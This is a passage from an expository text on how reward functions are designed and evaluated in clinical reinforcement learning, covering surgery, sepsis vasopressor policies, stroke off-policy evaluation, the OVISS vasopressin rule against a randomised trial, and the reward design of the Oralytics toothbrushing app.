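Surgery provides a simpler example of a hidden trade-off. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues (2026) used records of 50,021 operations to learn a policy that sets fluid and vasopressor doses every 15 minutes during surgery. The reward is +15 if the patient has no acute kidney injury in the three days after surgery and −15 otherwise. It loses 1.75 for each 15-minute interval with low blood pressure (a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or 20 per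 cent below the patient's usual level).

The reward is 30 points lower with a kidney injury than without one, so without discounting, about 17 intervals of low pressure (a little over four hours) lower it as much as a kidney injury does. The average operation in the training data lasted 16 intervals. Under this reward, avoiding one low interval is worth an extra 5.8 percentage points of kidney risk. In the data, 12 per cent of patients with low pressure during surgery developed a kidney injury, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Even if low pressure caused this whole difference, it would justify a penalty of only 0.6 points for the entire operation.

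This calculation assumes that the system receives the kidney reward once. Adiyeke and colleagues evaluated a separate version that gives the reward only at the end of surgery, which suggests that the main version may give it more often. If the main version gave ±15 in every interval of an average operation, a kidney injury would count as much as 274 low intervals, sixteen times as many as if the reward were given once.

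The researchers chose the rate and give no clinical derivation for it. A higher penalty might be reasonable because low pressure can also harm the heart and brain, but they do not report asking surgeons or patients how they would weigh these harms. They rejected an alternative reward because higher returns went with more kidney injuries and because the resulting actions were less like the physicians' actions. The first reason checks the reward against a measured outcome, while the second brings human prejudgement back in by using existing practice to choose the reward.

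Such choices can be very small. *medR* (2026) includes a sample reward program for kidney dialysis that scores some measurements by their distance from a healthy target. In one place the data suggest a tolerance of about 0.09, but the program uses 0.05, which a comment describes as a tighter penalty for the kidney.

### Inferring the reward from doctors' choices

Researchers can also try to infer the weights from doctors' decisions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward under which the recorded decisions would be close to optimal. Yu and Huang applied it to changes in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA and a shorter version of SOFA. They added blood oxygen pressure and blood clotting time, which were the most important measurements in a separate model for predicting death.

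Doctors' choices may not reveal the weights, however, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Riachi and colleagues describe an earlier study of ventilators and sedation that inferred seven weights. A policy trained with those weights agreed with doctors' sedative doses 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 per cent for one trained with equal weights. Although the two sets of weights were very different, the records gave little basis for choosing between them.

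The method also assumes that doctors' choices are already nearly right. Doctors choose a dose before knowing the outcome, so a reward inferred from their choices reflects what they expected to help, even if it is calculated from blood test results. It therefore inherits any mistake that doctors share.

Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, try to avoid this by ranking decisions. They first use clinically guided rules to pick out treatments that had immediate bad effects when a better option was evident, rather than taking the common shortcut of counting everything done for survivors as good and everything done for patients who died as bad. They train a bad policy on these treatments and a good one on the remaining records, then create a middling one by choosing between the two at random. Finally, they look for a reward that ranks the three policies correctly, hoping that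 a system trained on it will outperform the good one. The reward can correct errors that the rules detect, but a mistake whose harm appears only weeks later would be counted as good treatment.

### Learning a reward from discharge notes

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, use judgements that doctors write down after the outcome. They gave a language model the discharge summaries for 25,370 intensive-care stays and had it score each one from 1 to 5:

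- 1: an abrupt death that better care might have prevented
- 2: a death after a long or irreversible decline
- 3: survival in very poor condition
- 4: partial recovery
- 5: good recovery

Three doctors also scored 150 of the summaries. Their agreement with the model was 0.910 and their agreement with each other was 0.917, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

A second model then learned a reward for each four-hour window. For two patients i and j, where i has the higher score, training minimises

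w × log( 1 + exp( m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) ) )

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the sums of the patients' rewards. The margin m and the weight w both increase with the difference in scores, and w also depends on how much the summaries reveal about sepsis treatment. Each patient still has only one label, so the model has to work out how to divide it among the windows.

The five-point scale also sets the relative value of outcomes, with the same margin between an abrupt death and a prolonged one as between a prolonged death and survival in poor condition. Judging whether care could have prevented a death also requires an opinion about what would have happened with different care, which no measurement in the summary can determine.

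A later adjustment could also change the ranking. Tan and colleagues pass each window's reward through tanh to keep it between −1 and 1. This preserves the order of individual windows but can change the order of whole stays. With a scaling constant of 1, a stay with rewards of 3 and 0 has a higher total than a stay with rewards of 1 and 1 before the adjustment (3 versus 2), but a lower total afterwards (1.0 versus 1.5).

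The final reward tracked recovery, measured as days alive without organ support, better than a survival-only reward did (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.38), but it tracked death less closely (−0.57 against −0.64). When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and retrained the model, the correlations almost disappeared.

### What the policies recommended

The policies differ in whether they recommend more or less treatment than doctors gave. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. In a second database, doctors gave vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the system recommended them 30 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues' agent, when trained without clinical guidance, also recommended higher vasopressor doses than doctors gave. Using doctors' choices to guide it for milder cases, with SOFA below 5, lowered the doses, but they remained above the doctors'.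 In surgery, Adiyeke and colleagues' model recommended a lower vasopressor dose than the physician gave in 21 per cent of cases and a higher one in 10 per cent.

Raghu and colleagues' policy gave less fluid and vasopressor to the sickest patients, the opposite of normal practice. They suspected this was because the data contained too few severe cases. Riachi and colleagues describe another explanation, from Gottesman and colleagues. Doctors treat nearly all very sick patients aggressively, and these patients have high SOFA scores, which lower the reward, so aggressive treatment is associated with low reward in the records. The records contain almost no untreated patients at this level of illness, so they provide little evidence that doing nothing is worse. The extra SOFA points for vasopressors would also push the policy toward giving less of them.

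These studies differ in their data, patient states and algorithms as well as their rewards, so the rewards may not explain all the disagreement. Tan and colleagues isolated the reward's effect by changing only the reward. The policies trained on survival or SOFA recommended more intensive treatment than the one trained on discharge notes, but all had a similar statistical relationship with mortality. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) similarly compared three rewards for treating low blood pressure, and the resulting policies had similar estimated returns.

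### Vasopressors for patients near death

The most striking disagreement between learned policies and doctors concerns patients who were about to die. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) trained agents to choose one of nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor every hour. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, plus the SOFA terms, but not lactate, from Raghu and colleagues' reward. The agents consistently recommended vasopressors in states shortly before death. Doctors gave them in about 40 per cent of such states, and much less often in the last ten hours.

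The pattern persisted when the researchers changed how they sampled the training data, used a different learning algorithm, or required several networks to agree before recommending the drug. It also appeared in patients left out of the training data. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm, but all these checks used the same hospital's records and the same reward.

Doctors may be giving too little vasopressor treatment. The agents recommended vasopressors more often as blood pressure fell, which makes physiological sense, while doctors' use followed the SOFA score more closely than blood pressure. Nanayakkara and colleagues say these patients could benefit from more frequent treatment, but warn that the difference does not mean doctors are acting wrongly.

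They attribute the difference mainly to the reward, which depends almost entirely on the patient's final state. The SOFA terms are small, so starting norepinephrine lowers the reward by only about 0.25, which a 0.8-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would offset. A family may decide, after talking to the doctors, that further treatment would only prolong dying. But the reward gives no value to comfort or to the patient's wishes, so an agent would recommend the drug even if it raised the chance of survival only from 1 to 2 per cent.

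The family's decision to stop treatment can also distort what the agent learns about the drug, because the records did not include that decision. Suppose 100 patients have identical charts and the drug has no effect. The families of 20 patients decide to stop treatment, so those patients don't get the drug and all of them die. Doctors continue full treatment for the other 80 and give the drug to 40 of them. Of the 40 who get the drug, 24 survive, as do 24 of the 40 who don't. The records then show 60 per cent survival with the drug (24 of 40) and 40 per cent without it (24 of 60), so the agent would recommend the drug for all 100 patients.

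This kind of confounding and a reward that ignores the patient's wishes need different remedies. Adding a value for comfort would not correct the false benefit, and recording the family's decision would not make the reward reflect it. Comparing an agent with doctors also exaggerates small differences, because the agent always picks the action with the highest estimated value, however narrow the margin. This exaggeration is probably not the main cause here, because the estimated advantage of vasopressors grew as patients got worse.

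Komorowski and colleagues tried to remove cases where doctors had decided to stop treatment. They excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the recorded period and died within the next 24 hours. The AI Clinician still recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them, so decisions to stop treatment probably don't explain the whole difference. But that result covers sepsis patients in general. Repeating the analysis of patients near death with the same exclusion would show how much of the difference remains for them.

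## Whether gains claimed from hospital records are real

When Komorowski and colleagues reported that the AI Clinician chose better treatments than doctors, no doctor had yet followed its advice. Hospital records show how patients fared under the treatment they actually received, so survival is a grounded reward for the doctors' decisions. For a policy that nobody has used, researchers can only estimate from the same records what would have happened, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. These estimates can be wrong because of chance, facts missing from the chart or simple errors in preparing the data. A randomised trial has since tested part of what the records seemed to show about one sepsis drug, vasopressin.

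### Reweighting past patients

*Importance weighting* gives more weight to past patients whose treatment the new policy would have been more likely to choose than the doctors were. Suppose doctors gave less fluid to 20 of 100 patients and more fluid to the other 80, and a new policy would give less fluid to 60 and more to 40. Each of the 20 patients who received less fluid then counts three times (60/20), and each of the other 80 counts half (40/80).

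| | Patients | Survivors | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less fluid | 20 | 15 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 60 | 45 |
| More fluid | 80 | 56 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 40 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 71 | | 100 | 73 |

The estimated survival rate under the new policy is 73 per cent, compared with 71 per cent under the doctors. But this estimate leans on 20 patients for more than half of its weight. The *effective sample size* measures the loss:

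(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 100² / (20 × 3² + 80 × 0.5²) = 50

The 100 patients are about as informative as 50 patients treated under the new policy would have been.

With several decisions, a patient's weight is the product of the ratios at every decision:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_doc(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_doc(a_T|s_T)]

If a policy differs from practice enough to halve the effective sample size at each of ten decisions, the effective sample size falls to 1/1,024 of the number of patients. The 12,600 patients who were enough for the randomised trial of a fluid dose then provide only as much information as about 12. The margin of error on the survival rate is about 25 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect any plausible benefit.

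If a policy always makes one definite choice, a patient drops out of the estimate as soon as the doctor chooses differently, because a single mismatch reduces that patient's weight to zero. If doctors agree with the policy 90 per cent of the time at each of ten independent decisions, 35 per cent of patients match it on all ten. At 80 per cent agreement 11 per cent do, and at 50 per cent only 0.1 per cent. Importance weighting is therefore most reliable for policies that differ little from what doctors already do.

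Even short courses of treatment can have this problem. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies for preventing further clots after a stroke, using data from 44,894 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. There were only two decision points, but doctors strongly preferred some treatments. They gave 59 per cent of patients two antiplatelet drugs (which stop blood cells from clumping) and 1.7 per cent only one. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21 per cent of the total.

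### Estimating values instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids multiplying ratios. It repeatedly runs temporal-difference updates over the stored records, but takes the next action from the new policy instead of from the doctors. A patient whose third dose matched the policy contributes to the estimate for that step, even if no other dose matched. If the state is complete and the model can represent the true values, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the records cover each decision, as in the proof by Jia and colleagues.

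Some studies skip this step and report the values that the training algorithm assigned to its own policy. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these values overstated the result of fitted Q-evaluation by a factor of 5 to 131. This happens partly because a policy picks the treatment that looks best in the records, and chance makes some treatments look better than they are. Suppose five treatments all have 80 per cent survival and the records contain 100 patients for each. The highest observed survival rate will average about 85 per cent, so a policy that chooses that treatment will appear to gain about 5 percentage points over doctors who choose at random.

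### When doctors see more than the chart

The estimate of 73 per cent in the fluid example is right only if doctors chose the dose for reasons recorded in the chart. Suppose the amount of fluid makes no difference to survival. Of the 100 patients, 55 look less ill at the bedside, and 80 per cent of them survive. The other 45 look more ill, and 60 per cent of them survive. Doctors don't write this impression down, but they act on it, giving less fluid to 15 of the 55 who look less ill and only 5 of the 45 who look more ill.

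Of the 20 patients who get less fluid, 12 + 3 = 15 survive. Of the 80 who get more, 32 + 24 = 56 survive. These numbers match the table, yet survival would be 71 per cent under any policy. The apparent gain of 2 points comes entirely from doctors using their impression of each patient to choose the amount of fluid. Fitted Q-evaluation would produce the same error, because the chart doesn't record which of the two kinds each patient is.

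Errors in preparing the data can create false gains even when the chart is complete. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at two o'clock, doctors start a vasopressor at half past two, and the pressure recovers by three. A researcher who divides the record into four-hour windows might describe the patient's state by the average readings from noon to four, and pair it with the dose given in the same window. The state then includes the collapse and the response to the drug, which nobody could have known at noon. *Off by a Beat* (Tang et al., 2026) identified this kind of timing error, which inflates results by letting later events inform earlier decisions. Pairing each treatment with readings from the previous window prevents this, but the system then has to work with older information.

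### A gain that depended on the reward

The stroke study also tested whether an apparent gain remained when the reward was changed. Its main outcome was disability at three months, measured on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard final reward was minus the score divided by 6, with another 0.3 subtracted if the patient died and 0.1 added if the score was 0 or 1. A second version added a penalty if the patient's condition worsened markedly within 72 hours.

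Rhee suspected that these rewards mostly reflected how ill patients were when they arrived. A model given no information about treatment could explain 70 per cent of the variation in three-month disability. The corrected reward therefore used the difference between actual and predicted disability. A patient with a predicted score of 4 and an actual score of 3 gets −0.5 under the standard reward and +0.17 under the corrected one. The table shows the gain over doctors' decisions, as estimated by fitted Q-evaluation. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if there were no real difference.

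| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, corrected for prognosis | 0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, both corrected | 0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | 0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, corrected for prognosis | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

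Rhee calls this problem *reward-embedded confounding*. The reward partly reflects how ill the patient was at the start, and some of that is wrongly counted as an effect of treatment. Subtracting a prediction made from the patient's condition on arrival tests the estimate. The prediction is the same whichever policy treats the patient, so subtracting it cannot change the true difference between two given policies. If the estimated difference changes, either the evaluation was inaccurate or training on the new reward produced a different policy. Both may have happened here, because the corrected reward also drops the separate terms for death and near-complete recovery.

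All the gains were small even before the correction. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is 0.06 of a point. The correction may also remove some of the real benefit, up to 27 per cent by Rhee's cautious estimate, but restoring that would raise 0.0033 only to about 0.0045. There was probably little to gain in these hospitals, because more than 80 per cent of the patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots) already received the anticoagulants that guidelines recommend. The null result is weaker evidence about treatments on which doctors disagree, such as vasopressin in septic shock.

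### Learning when to start vasopressin

Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine and may add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels by a different mechanism. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026) reports that current guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. All norepinephrine doses below are in this unit.

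*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule for when to start vasopressin. The researchers trained a system on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to decide, in each hour of treatment up to 120 hours, whether to start the drug. They then compared its recommendations with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients in 227 other US hospitals.

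| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The two columns describe different groups of patients. Most patients the rule would treat never received vasopressin from their doctors, and many were presumably less ill. The lower median norepinephrine dose therefore reflects wider use of vasopressin as well as an earlier start in patients who would have received it anyway. The pattern also varied by hospital. In the Boston data, vasopressin would have started at a lower norepinephrine dose under the rule than it did under doctors, but later, at a median of five hours after onset rather than four.

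When doctors' decisions matched the rule, patients had lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). For a group with 40 per cent mortality, that would mean a fall to about 35 per cent. A drug decision that saved five patients in a hundred would be a major advance in sepsis care.

### What the vasopressin reward paid for

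The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website about intensive-care research, lists the points that made up the reward:

- −20 for death
- +1 for each hour survived
- +1 if lactate fell over the next six hours
- +1 if low blood pressure rose to the target over the next four hours
- +3 if the SOFA score fell over the next six hours
- +1 if the norepinephrine dose fell over the next four hours

Several of these can improve without any benefit to survival. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets doctors reduce norepinephrine. On the standard SOFA scale, cutting norepinephrine from above 0.1 µg/kg/min to that level or below lowers the score by one point, and the scale doesn't count vasopressin. Replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin can therefore earn reward both for the lower dose and for apparently healthier organs.

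The overlapping time windows multiply this effect. Suppose the norepinephrine dose falls in the fourth hour after vasopressin starts, and the SOFA score falls by a point as a result. If the system recalculates the reward each hour, four successive windows include these changes, and each adds 1 point for the dose and 3 for the score. One change of drugs then adds 16 points, nearly as much as the penalty for death subtracts. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, make the same objection more generally, warning that repeated small rewards could outweigh the penalty for dying.

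The hourly point for survival also gives fewer points to patients who recover quickly, because the record stops when a patient recovers from shock or leaves intensive care. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival, the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours and loses 20 points for dying.

Using importance weighting, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule would raise the average reward by 31 points, with a confidence interval from 15 to 52. If these are the same points as in the list, avoided death penalties can account for only a small part of the gain. Mortality was at most 43 per cent in the outside datasets, so preventing every death would avoid at most 8.6 penalty points per patient. The rest would have to come from hours survived and the intermediate measurements. When the researchers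 gave all the components other than death equal weight, the rule's reward was no longer higher than the doctors', so the result depended on weights that The Bottom Line considers arbitrary.

Another problem is the limited overlap between the rule's decisions and the doctors'. In at least 56 per cent of all patients (87 minus 31), the rule would start vasopressin but the doctors never did. In a strict comparison, none of these patients would match the rule throughout their treatment, and the others would match only if their doctors had started the drug in the same hour. The Bottom Line adds that importance weighting gives least weight to cases where the rule and the doctors disagree, which are the cases of most interest. The training method also did not penalise recommending a treatment that doctors had never given in a similar situation.

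### How much hidden confounding would be enough

The mortality result counts deaths directly, so it avoids most of the problems with the reward, but it could still be confounded. Murray and colleagues list several factors missing from the data that affect both treatment and survival, including antibiotics and whether surgeons had removed or drained the source of infection.

Suppose vasopressin has no effect on survival. Of 200 patients with identical charts, 100 have teams that give antibiotics promptly, and 65 per cent of them survive. The other 100 have slower teams, and 55 per cent survive. The prompt teams start vasopressin early in 60 of their patients, and the slower teams do so in 20. Of the 80 patients who get vasopressin early, 50 survive (39 with prompt teams and 11 with slower ones). Of the other 120, 70 survive (26 and 44). Mortality is 37.5 per cent with early vasopressin and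 41.7 per cent without it, a ratio of 0.90, even though the drug has no effect.

This is about the size of the OVISS result. When an outcome is as common as death is in these patients, the square root of the odds ratio gives a rough risk ratio, and the square root of 0.81 is 0.90. Researchers often describe how fragile such a result is with an *E-value*, the strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away. Writing R for the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1, the formula is

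E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

With R = 1 / 0.90 = 1.11, the E-value is 1.46, as Kalimouttou and colleagues reported. A factor that raised both the chance of matching the rule and the chance of survival could affect one of them less if it affected the other more, as the antibiotics do in the example. For the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect, an odds ratio of 0.91, the E-value is only 1.27.

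A large E-value does not prove that a gain is real either. Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101 in the stroke study, but that gain mostly disappeared when the reward changed. Rhee's calculation divides the gain by its standard error, so a tiny effect can have a large E-value if the estimate is precise.

Among other checks, Kalimouttou and colleagues tested whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which it should not affect, and found no association. This test can expose some faults in the analysis, but it would miss the effect of late antibiotics, which would raise deaths in odd and even hours alike. The agreement among the outside hospitals is stronger evidence, since it makes a quirk of the California data unlikely. It does less to rule out confounding, because good teams may well give both antibiotics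 and vasopressin quickly wherever they work.

Randomised trials had already given some reason for caution. Murray and colleagues cite pooled results in which vasopressin and related drugs had a mortality ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. In the 2016 VANISH trial, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, and Hiroto and colleagues report that mortality did not differ significantly from that with norepinephrine alone. The earlier VASST trial also found no overall benefit, but patients with less severe shock seemed to do better on vasopressin, so there was still an argument for starting it early.

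### The randomised trial

Many readers took OVISS to show that patients do better when doctors start vasopressin earlier. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, said the study showed this but did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

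However, a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in autumn 2026 found that earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes, according to *Septischer Schock* (2026), a Deutsches Ärzteblatt news report from Salt Lake City. The trial is almost certainly VASSPR, the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial. Intermountain Health, a hospital group in the same city, sponsored VASSPR to test earlier vasopressin, and enrolment was due to end in July 2025.

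*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between two strategies for starting vasopressin. A random draw decided which strategy each hospital used first. Nurses started vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached a norepinephrine equivalent of 0.1 under one strategy and 0.4 under the other. The ordering software defaulted to the assigned threshold, but doctors could override it for any patient. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days.

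This design addresses the antibiotics problem because a patient's strategy depends on the hospital and month in which treatment begins, not on how ill the patient looks or how quickly the team works. The analysis also keeps every patient in the assigned group, even when doctors departed from the threshold. Excluding those patients would bring the doctors' impressions back into the comparison.

An analysis of hospital records can still suggest the opposite of what a trial found. A week after the German report, de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, described 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol set the threshold at 0.25. Mortality was 30.6 per cent when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6 per cent when they did not. The association remained after adjustment for severity and other recorded differences, but de Nadal warns that it may not be causal.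 Timing alone could produce some of it, because a patient who reached the threshold and died before anyone could set up the infusion would count as a departure from the protocol, even if the doctors intended to follow it.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial is strong evidence against the general claim that starting vasopressin earlier saves many lives, but it could have missed a smaller benefit. Peltan and colleagues expected about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33 to 27.6 per cent. They also expected that about 30 per cent of patients would never reach the lower threshold, so the strategy could not affect them. Mortality among the rest would have had to drop by almost 8 percentage points to produce that overall fall.

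An effect the size of the OVISS association would be smaller than that. Peltan and colleagues assumed 40 per cent mortality among patients who reached the lower threshold. An odds ratio of 0.81 would reduce this to 35 per cent and lower mortality in the whole trial by about 3.5 percentage points. On the planned numbers, the trial had roughly a 44 per cent chance of detecting such an effect. Running two months longer than the calculation assumed would raise that chance a little, while doctors ignoring the assigned threshold would lower it. The trial was far too small to detect a true effect near the pooled ratio of 0.95, which would take more than 12,000 patients in each arm.

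The trial also did not test the OVISS rule itself. It compared two fixed thresholds, while the rule uses lactate, organ failure, time since onset and other readings. For half of the patients it would treat, the rule started vasopressin at norepinephrine doses between 0.08 and 0.45, a range that includes both trial thresholds. Romain Pirracchio, the senior author of OVISS, says in HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* that no single rule suits everyone. A rule tailored to each patient could in principle save lives by treating some patients early and others late, even if changing the threshold for everyone makes no difference on average.

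So far, though, there is little evidence that adapting treatment to each patient is what helps. Kalimouttou and colleagues found that their rule did better than simple ones, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 or lactate exceeds 4. Murray and colleagues object that these simple rules start the drug later than current practice recommends, and suggest thresholds of 0.25 for norepinephrine or 2 for lactate. A comparison with late thresholds cannot show whether the rule did better because it adapts to each patient or just because it starts the drug early, and the trial has now made it much less likely that starting early helps.

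Researchers could settle this by having hospitals alternate between the learned rule and a fixed threshold, as in VASSPR. If the rule lowered mortality from 40 to 35 per cent, the trial would need about 1,500 patients per arm, before adjusting for similarities among patients in the same hospital. Thirteen hospitals have already run a trial almost that large.

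## Health programmes that learn from their own users

In some phone apps that remind people to brush their teeth, walk or take their pills, an algorithm chooses actions for users, observes the results and changes its policy while the trial is still running. An unhelpful reminder usually does little harm, so these trials need less justification than letting an algorithm experiment with drugs for septic shock in a hospital.

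### Learning during the trial

In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) use the term *online* for algorithms that keep learning while a programme runs. At each decision time, the algorithm uses the user's recent behaviour to set the probability of sending a prompt, and a random draw then determines whether the prompt is sent. At regular intervals, often weekly, the algorithm revises its estimates using all the data collected so far.

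The random draw removes the main weakness of hospital records. Suppose the algorithm sends a prompt on 70 per cent of the evenings that follow a skipped morning brushing. The other 30 per cent are a fair comparison group, because only chance decided which evenings got a prompt. Off-policy evaluation also becomes easier, since researchers know the probability of every action and don't have to estimate it from doctors' past choices. For this reason, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recommend considering limits that keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1 in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*.

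A *micro-randomised trial* randomises each person again at every decision time. It works best for a *proximal outcome*, one that follows within hours of the action, such as the quality of the next brushing. The *distal outcome* is the lasting benefit the programme is meant to produce, such as less tooth decay, which takes months or years to appear. With 72 people and 140 decisions each, a trial has 10,080 proximal outcomes but only 72 distal ones. Everyone also receives prompts at some decision times and not at others, so the trial has no unprompted group with which to compare tooth decay.

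Designers therefore reward the algorithm for the proximal outcome, which is a surrogate for the distal one. The gap between the two varies a good deal across programmes.

| Programme | What the algorithm decides | Proximal outcome | Distal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | Whether to send a prompt before each brushing | Quality of the next brushing | Less dental disease |
| HeartSteps | Whether to suggest a walk | Steps in the next 30 minutes | Lasting physical activity |
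| LowSalt4Life 2 | Whether to send a reminder at a shop or restaurant | Opening the app within 30 minutes | Less salt in the diet |
| REINFORCE | What kind of text message to send each day | Taking diabetes pills that day | Better control of blood sugar |
| PEARL | The theme and time of a daily message | Steps in the next 24 hours | Better health from regular activity |

### Why researchers fix the reward in advance

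Researchers publish the design of a preregistered trial, including any algorithm that is part of the treatment, before the trial starts. Changing the reward halfway through would leave other scientists unsure which treatment the trial had tested. Trella and colleagues call such design choices a "one-way door" in their guidelines. The registration of the first Oralytics trial, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), appeared ten months before the trial began.

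This rule protects the result, but designers have to choose the reward using only earlier data and their own judgement. If users find a way to score well without getting healthier, the algorithm will keep encouraging that behaviour until the trial ends. The reward must also reach the algorithm reliably before each update, which rules out some of the better measurements.

### Good brushing minus the cost of nagging

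Oralytics combines an app with an electric toothbrush that has sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, an hour before the user normally brushes, its algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, measure the quality of each brushing as

Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the brushing time in seconds and P is the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap at 180 keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long. The researchers also considered how evenly people brushed the four quarters of the mouth, but the toothbrush captured this in only about 82 per cent of sessions in a pilot study.

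Rewarding Q alone would have encouraged too many prompts. The researchers assumed that a prompt never makes the next brushing worse, so withholding one would never increase a reward based only on that brushing. But people who receive too many prompts may get annoyed or stop noticing them, and later prompts lose their effect.

An algorithm that modelled these delayed effects would have to estimate how each prompt changes the user's future state. The researchers expected too little data for that, so they used a *contextual bandit*, a simpler algorithm that learns which action earns the most immediate reward in each state. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. To make up for the missing future, they subtracted a cost from the reward whenever the algorithm sent a prompt:

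R = Q − C

C = ξ₁ × [1 if recent quality > 111 and recent prompting > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [1 if recent prompting > 0.8]

Recent quality and recent prompting are weighted averages over the last 14 decision times, with the latest counting for about 11 per cent and the oldest for about 4 per cent. The first cost term applies to people who already brush well and have been prompted about half the time or more. The second applies to anyone prompted about 80 per cent of the time or more. The weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ (xi) set the size of each cost in seconds of brushing.

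The cost has a precise role in the theory. An algorithm that plans ahead should send a prompt only if

E[Q | prompt] − E[Q | no prompt] > E[V(s′) | no prompt] − E[V(s′) | prompt]

where V(s′) is the value of the user's next state. The left side is the immediate gain in brushing, and the right side is the future brushing that the prompt destroys. A bandit treats the right side as zero, and C replaces that zero with a rough guess. Unlike potential-based shaping, this change is meant to alter the policy that the algorithm prefers, because the policy that maximises immediate reward is the wrong one.

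The researchers planned to set both weights to 100, which equates one excess prompt with 100 seconds of lost brushing, such as two seconds at each of the next 50 sessions. Suppose a prompt raises the chance that someone brushes from 60 to 70 per cent, and a typical session scores 110. The immediate gain is 11 seconds, far below the penalty. For a good brusher who has received prompts more than 80 per cent of the time, both terms apply and the penalty is 200, which exceeds the highest possible score. At these weights the penalty is close to a ban on further prompts. The algorithm can only approximate the ban, because it models a prompt's benefit as a straight-line function of the two averages, which can't reproduce a sudden step.

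### Tuning the cost on simulated people

The earlier brushing studies included no prompts, so they gave no evidence of how people respond to them. Trella and colleagues built a simulator from the brushing records of 13 people and added assumed effects of prompting. When a simulated person had received too many prompts, the effect of later ones shrank to 80 per cent of its original size, 50 per cent or nothing, depending on the version of the simulator. If the algorithm had cut back on prompts a week later, the person's original responsiveness returned.

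The researchers tested a range of weights in each version, with 100 simulated trials of 72 people for each combination. They compared brushing quality without subtracting the penalty. Setting both weights to zero gave the worst result in all three versions, for the average user and for users at the 25th percentile. Heavier penalties worked better when over-prompting did more damage.

This result comes partly from the simulation's design, because the simulated people lost interest at exactly the thresholds that triggered the penalty. The penalty therefore took effect just when it was needed. Real people may tire of prompts much earlier, or for other reasons, such as dull messages. The simulations show that a well-timed penalty can make up for an algorithm's focus on immediate rewards, but they can't show that the thresholds suit real users.

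### What the Oralytics algorithm learned

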